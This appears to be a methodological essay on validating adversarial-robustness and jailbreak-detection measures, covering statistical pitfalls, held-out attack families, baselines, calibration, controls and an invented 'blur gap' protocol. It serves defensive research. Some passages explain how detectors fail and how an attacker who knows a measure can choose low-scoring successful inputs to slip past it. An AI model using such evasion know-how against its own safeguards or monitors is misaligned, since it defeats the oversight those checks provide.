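| Claimed meaning | Outcome to compare with | One data point |
|---|---|---|
| Size | true length of the perturbation | one attacked input |
| Effect | whether the attacker's goal was reached | one attacked input on one model |
| Capability | success rate at a stated budget | one attack method |
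| Vulnerability | success rate of a fixed set of attacks | one model |
| Detectability | verdict of a stated detector | one input |

Researchers should also fix the budget, the number of tries and the judge in advance, since a success rate depends on all three. If they choose these afterwards, they can pick the combination that makes the measure look best.

Testing a measure on one kind of data point, such as models, gives little evidence about how it performs on another, such as prompts. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) places 79 language models on a map according to how similarly they behave. Positions on the map correlate with the models' overall jailbreak success rates, even when the researchers build the map from harmless prompts. Such a map might help someone choose a model, but it can't predict which prompt will succeed,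 because every prompt sent to the same model gets the same value.

Suppose three models have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and an attack succeeds on 2, 5 and 8 of ten inputs respectively. The correlation between score and success rate is exactly 1, but three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. If a researcher gives each input its model's score and pools all 30 inputs, the AUROC for success against failure is 0.77. This reflects only differences between the models. Within each model, the AUROC is 0.5 because all ten inputs have the same score, so the score can't predict which of them the attack will succeed on.

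### Failed attacks and clean inputs

A measure of effect has to separate attacks that succeed from attacks that fail, so testing it requires both. Some studies keep only the successes, as Puccetti and colleagues did in 2023. That can be reasonable in a study of detection, but without failures there are no success-failure pairs to compare, so the AUROC is undefined.

In a milder form of the problem, called range restriction, the outcome still varies but only slightly. Suppose a researcher tests six attacks.

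| Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% | 30% | 60% | 95% | 97% | 94% |

The correlation is 0.93 over all six attacks but −0.33 over the three strongest. A researcher who tested only those three would conclude that the measure is useless or even backwards, although the attacks' success rates differ by no more than three points, which may be noise.

Real comparisons can look like the right-hand half of this table. In the tests by Lorenz and colleagues, every attack succeeded on 95% to 100% of images. Detection rates varied widely, so the data can show which attacks are easy to detect, but almost nothing about what makes an attack succeed. Smaller budgets and better-defended models would produce a more useful mix of outcomes.

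An attack should be counted as a failure only if it ran without crashing. Cinà and colleagues found that some attack programs in public libraries crash under certain conditions. A crash looks like a failed attack in the results, but it gives no information about the perturbation.

Clean inputs are not failed attacks, and counting them as such can make an attack detector look like a measure of attack effect. Suppose a score is 1 for every attacked input and 0 for every clean one, and the data contain 10 successful attacks, 10 failed attacks and 80 clean inputs. The score is the same for successful and failed attacks. But if the researcher compares the successes with everything else, each success scores higher than the 80 clean inputs and ties with the 10 failed attacks. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (80 + 0.5 × 10)/90, or about 0.94.

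### Relations that reverse when groups are pooled

A measure can increase with attack success across a whole data set even though it decreases with attack success within every group in that data set. In this example, a researcher runs two attacks, each in two settings.

| Attack | Measure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 |
| A | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | 3 | 0.9 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 |

The pooled correlation is about 0.81, but within each attack it is −1. The pooled figure is positive because the measure is higher for B, the more successful attack. If an operator used the measure to compare two inputs made by the same unknown attack, it would rank them in the wrong order for either attack. There is also little support for using it to measure capability, since the four rows contain only two attack methods.

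Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) looked for it among measures of vulnerability. They trained 1,344 image classifiers that differed in eight choices, such as architecture and training method. The outcome they measured was the robust generalisation gap, an attack's success rate on new images minus its rate on the training images.

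One of their measures, computed from the size of a network's weights, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the gap among networks of the same architecture, but only 0.18 over all networks. The correlation over all networks is lower because differences in the measure then mostly reflect architecture, with values from roughly 50 to 100 for one architecture and from 140 to 200 for another. In a separate collection of public models trained on CIFAR-100, a similar measure had a correlation of 0.55 within an architecture and 0.09 overall.

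Pooling can also hide that a measure works for only one group. An earlier study had proposed boundary thickness, a version of the distance between classes, after comparing models with the same kind of adversarial training. Kim and colleagues confirmed a strong correlation for that kind of training, but the correlation across all training methods was −0.02.

The remedy is to compute the correlation separately for each attack, model and budget, and to plot the points. Averaging these correlations isn't enough, because they can vary widely. When Kim and colleagues varied one training choice at a time, the correlations often had a standard deviation above 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1.

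### Circular tests

A test is circular if the researcher computes the measure using the same attack whose success the measure should predict. Kent's correlation between the susceptibility ratio and accuracy after attack had this weakness.

How well a measure correlates with robustness can depend heavily on whether it is computed on clean or attacked images. Kim and colleagues measured the margin, which is how far the probability of the correct class exceeds that of the most probable other class. The average margin had a correlation of 0.24 with the robust generalisation gap on clean images and 0.79 on images attacked with PGD, though the same PGD attack also defines the gap.

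The overlap is greater still because the researchers computed the margins on the training images. An attacked image has a negative margin exactly when the attack has succeeded, so the average margin is closely tied to the attack's success rate on the training images. That rate is one of the two numbers whose difference is the gap, so part of the 0.79 probably comes from how the margin and the gap are calculated. The researchers chose PGD for consistency and to save computation. The result is still useful to someone who trains models and wants to diagnose overfitting, but it doesn't show that the margin would predict the success of a different attack.

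A shared judge can cause the same problem for language models. Luo and colleagues note that several of the attacks they tested used Llama Guard 3 to guide the search, so those attacks were in effect tuned to its verdicts. They therefore needed a second judge that was not used in the search. A measure fitted to one judge's verdicts also needs to be checked against a second judge.

### Attacks and data sets kept out of the fitting

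An operator facing an unknown attack needs to know how well a measure works on attacks that its builders did not use. A random split of the data can't show this, because it puts examples of every attack in both the training and test sets. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which detects attacks from a record of a network's internal processing, trained one detector on a mixture of attacks and tested it on each attack separately. The paper declines to call this detector "attack-agnostic", because the training data included examples of every attack in the test.

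Testing a measure on a held-out attack means little if similar attacks were used to fit it, so the whole family has to be left out of the fitting. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on FGSM alone. The detector averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks such as BIM and PGD. On TIPIM, which the paper describes as a more physical kind of perturbation, its macro-F1 score (the average F1 over the clean and attacked classes) was 84.39%.

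*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of predicting whether attacks succeed, as opposed to detecting them. The researchers applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful prompts and trained classifiers on the hidden states of five language models to predict which attempts would work. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the classifiers were right at least 70% of the time on familiar methods, and over 80% for three of the models. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of training at a time. Mean accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70%, and many classifiers did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training.

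Transfer can also be nearly perfect. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left out, in turn, each of four families of attacks that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. Since all four families have the same goal, they may share a trace that any such attack would leave. The benign prompts may also have differed from all the attacks in some irrelevant way, which the split by family would not reveal.

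In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) investigated that second possibility by training classifiers on a language model's internal states to recognise malicious prompts from 18 data sets. In ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from each data set appear in both the training and the test portions, the AUROC was 0.996 for Llama-3.1-8B. When Fomin left out a whole data set at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912. For three other models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

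Many of the data sets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could get the right answer by recognising which data set a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source data set from the same internal states 89.1% of the time. But single-class data sets did not fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five data sets that contained both kinds of prompt.

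The model is another thing to vary. In Fomin's tests, a classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in one left-out data set when it used Llama's internal states, but none when it used the internal states of a small Qwen model. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), an older image detector caught 51% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on the network it was fitted to and 17% of those on another network. The paper's own detector caught 100% on the first network and 97% on the second.

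### Simple baselines

A complicated measure has to outperform a simple one on the same inputs. For images, the obvious baselines are the norm of the perturbation and the model's confidence. An operator can't compute the true norm, but researchers can in a laboratory, and comparing the new measure with it shows whether the measure captures anything beyond the perturbation's size. For text, the baselines include prompt length and the words themselves.

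Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared classifiers trained on hidden states with naive Bayes, which here used only counts of single words and short runs of words. On familiar data, the hidden-state classifiers were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so a near-perfect result was little evidence that the hidden states were needed. On unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, the hidden-state classifiers' accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%.

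A detector's lead over a baseline can disappear under a harder data split. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) compares a detector of sudden entropy changes with a simpler baseline that scores a window of tokens. With one attack family left out at a time, the new detector's average F1 score at its standard setting was 0.45 to 0.49, against 0.47 to 0.51 for the baseline. The comparison somewhat favoured the baseline, because the researchers picked its best window for each test after seeing the results.

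When attack families differ widely in success, it is also essential to include a baseline that predicts the average success rate of each attack's family. In the example with attacks A and B, this baseline would predict 0.25 and 0.85, and no prediction would be off by more than 0.05. Luo and colleagues included such a baseline when they trained a classifier on jailbreak success. The classifier's AUROC was 0.156 higher than the baseline's, so it had learned more than how to tell attack families apart.

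### Calibration and uncertainty

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't test whether a measure is calibrated. In a calibrated measure, attacks with a predicted success probability of 70% succeed about 70% of the time. Suppose a measure gives four attacks probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the first two succeed. The AUROC is a perfect 1. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.36)/4 = 0.225, only slightly better than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 every time. An operator who acted on every prediction above 0.5 would treat all four attacks as successes.

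Luo and colleagues tested how well the ranking, calibration and threshold of their harmfulness score generalised to new prompts. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies. The last column uses a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

| Prompts | AUROC | Calibration error | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 |
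| WildJailbreak, another collection | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 |

The ranking got worse, but the calibration and the threshold worsened more. Adjusting the scores to fit the original data reduced the error there from 0.045 to 0.009, but raised it from 0.041 to 0.171 on another set of prompts where the score had been working well.

Setting a threshold from clean inputs alone is more realistic for an operator who has no examples of the attack. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) set the threshold on clean development images, aiming for 2% false alarms, before looking at the test images. This works only if clean inputs stay the same. When Luo and colleagues transferred such a threshold to WildJailbreak, it caught 3% of harmful prompts, compared with 25% for a threshold chosen on WildJailbreak itself.

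Every figure also needs a confidence interval, which should be wider when the inputs are related than when they are independent. Suppose a test uses 20 attacked versions of each of ten photographs, and results for versions of the same photograph have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 200 images give about as much information as 200/10.5 = 19 independent ones. A clustered bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly resampling the photographs, each with all its versions, and recomputing the result. Luo and colleagues resampled base requests and attack families in this way to estimate how many independent results their 23 were equivalent to.

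Shuffling the labels is a useful check on the whole procedure. When Luo and colleagues randomly reassigned which attacks had succeeded and retrained their success classifier, its AUROC averaged 0.497, with a standard deviation of 0.072. The average near 0.5 suggests that the procedure wasn't leaking the labels to the classifier. With that much spread, a single AUROC of 0.6 on so few successes could easily be luck.

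### Controls

A control is an input that differs from ordinary clean inputs but is not an attack. If a measure responds to controls as strongly as to attacks, it is responding to something other than the attack, such as noise or unfamiliar style.

The most basic control is random noise of the same size as the perturbation. *A Few Large Shifts* tests its image detector on noisy images that the classifier still labels as before. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, the detector flagged 4.5% of images with noise of 8/255, but 17.5% with noise of 32/255. The share flagged rose proportionally more with stricter thresholds. One that flagged 1% of clean images flagged 12.4% of images at the larger noise level.

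The control noise should resemble the attack in every way except that it isn't designed to fool the model. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. On one standard photograph of peppers, FGSM raised this statistic to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, while a smooth change of equal amplitude changed it by less than 1%. Since the amplitudes were equal, the statistic isn't a measure of amplitude. Random pixel noise would be a harder test, because Corbino describes FGSM and PGD perturbations as nearly random at the level of pixels, and ordinary camera noise might raise the statistic too.

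The next control is harmless processing, since most pictures online have been compressed, resized or filtered. Pedraza and colleagues used such operations to test whether an attack's signature survives, but clean images should be processed the same way. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) looks for attacks on deepfake detectors by modifying each image and checking how unstable the detectors' outputs are. On a test set of 24,404 images, genuine pictures saved as low-quality JPEGs almost always caused a false alarm.

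Unusual but clean inputs matter most for text. Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Their classifiers flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the classifiers recognised at least 83% as harmless, so the phrasing had caused most of the errors. Harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), produced false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

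Researchers should apply any transformation to both groups in a comparison. Luo and colleagues encoded harmful prompts with simple text codes but left the benign ones unchanged, and their score had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A count of character frequencies did better, at 0.997 or more, because the code alone was enough to tell the groups apart. When they encoded both groups, the score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52.

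### Attackers who know the measure

Held-out attacks test a measure against attackers who were not trying to evade it. An attacker who knows the measure can look for inputs that succeed and also score low. Suppose 80 of an attacker's 100 successful inputs would score above the alarm threshold. If the attacker sends all 100, the operator sees a strong link between high scores and success. If the attacker can work out the scores and sends only the other 20, every successful attack the operator sees has a low score, and the link disappears even though the model and the measure have not changed.

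This is why researchers test defences against adaptive attackers, who know how the defence works. Fomin warns that holding out data sets does not show how a defence performs against such attackers, and cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences for language models. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a detector trained on PGD images against four other attacks and, in a separate evaluation, against attacks designed with the detector in mind.

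An adaptive test that fails to break a measure is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because a more skilful attacker might still break it. New kinds of attack also keep appearing. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, model the attacker's knowledge as a set of attack types that can only grow over time. They report that on a benchmark with a wide range of attacks, the best defence kept only 3.3% accuracy against its worst-case attack. They want defenders to plan for quick updates after deployment, and a validated measure would need retesting on the same schedule.

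A proven bound is different. If no perturbation within a budget can change a label, that remains true however much the attacker knows.

Weaker measures can still be useful when no opponent can respond to them. A research team may want to know whether one test set contains more disruptive attacks than another, or a company may want to sort last year's incidents by likely severity. Archived inputs can't change in response to the measure, so a reliable link between the measure and outcomes on held-out attacks may be enough, as long as the attackers who produced those inputs didn't know the measure either. This is more plausible if the measure was invented after the incidents than if it was already public.

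### A protocol for an imaginary measure

The "blur gap" is an invented measure for an image classifier. An operator blurs the received image slightly, runs the classifier on both versions, and takes the L2 distance between the two lists of logits. The operator does not need the clean original image.

The claim to be tested is that, among attacked images sent to one named classifier, a larger blur gap means a higher chance that the attack produced a wrong label. Each data point is an attacked image that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Before the test, the researchers use pilot runs on spare photographs to choose three budgets for each attack, so that the attack sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

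All versions of a photograph stay in the same row of this table.

| Data | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 2,000 photographs attacked with FGSM and PGD | turn the blur gap into a probability of success |
| Threshold | 2,000 other photographs, clean | set an alarm level with 2% false alarms |
| Familiar test | 1,000 new photographs, FGSM and PGD | show the best case |
| Main test | 1,000 new photographs, attacked by query-only, few-pixel, warping and simulated-weather methods | test unseen families |
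| Transfer test | another photograph collection and two other classifiers | find out how far the result extends |
| Controls | 1,000 clean photographs with equal-sized noise, with JPEG compression, and of unusual scenes | measure false alarms |
| Adaptive test | 500 new photographs, attacked by a separate team that knows the blur gap | test an informed attacker |

The researchers then report:

1. the AUROC for successful against failed attacks, separately for each attack and budget, with a 95% interval from resampling whole photographs;
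2. the difference between that AUROC and those of three baselines on the same images: the classifier's confidence, the true L2 norm, and the length of the difference between the image and a JPEG copy;
3. the Brier score, and a comparison of predicted with actual success rates;
4. the share of images above the alarm level among successful attacks, failed attacks, clean photographs and each control.

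With 200 successes and 200 failures from different photographs, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.75. With only 20 of each, the interval would be too wide for the result to mean much.

They also write down beforehand how they will read the results.

| Test | Counts for the blur gap | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen families | interval above 0.5 for every family | interval below 0.5 for any family |
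| Within each attack and budget | larger gap goes with more success | relation appears only after pooling |
| Baselines | clear lead over all three | confidence or size does as well |
| Calibration | predictions of 70% come true 60% to 80% of the time | predictions of 70% come true 30% of the time |
| Controls | at most 4% above the alarm level | JPEG copies set off the alarm as often as attacks do |
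| Informed attacker | AUROC stays clearly above 0.5 | AUROC falls to 0.5 or lower |

If an interval includes 0.5, the result is inconclusive and more data is needed. If only the last row gives a bad result, the blur gap would be ruled out as an alarm, but it could still be used to describe an archive.

Suppose the AUROC is 0.74 for query-only attacks, 0.71 for warping, 0.69 for simulated weather and 0.41 for few-pixel attacks, each ±0.05. By the rule in the table, the claim has failed, even though the average of 0.64 looks modestly successful. An operator who doesn't know which kind of attack has arrived can't tell whether a large blur gap is a bad sign or a good one. The researchers could narrow the claim to attacks that change most of the pixels, but they would then need to test it on new attacks, because they chose the exception after seeing these results.
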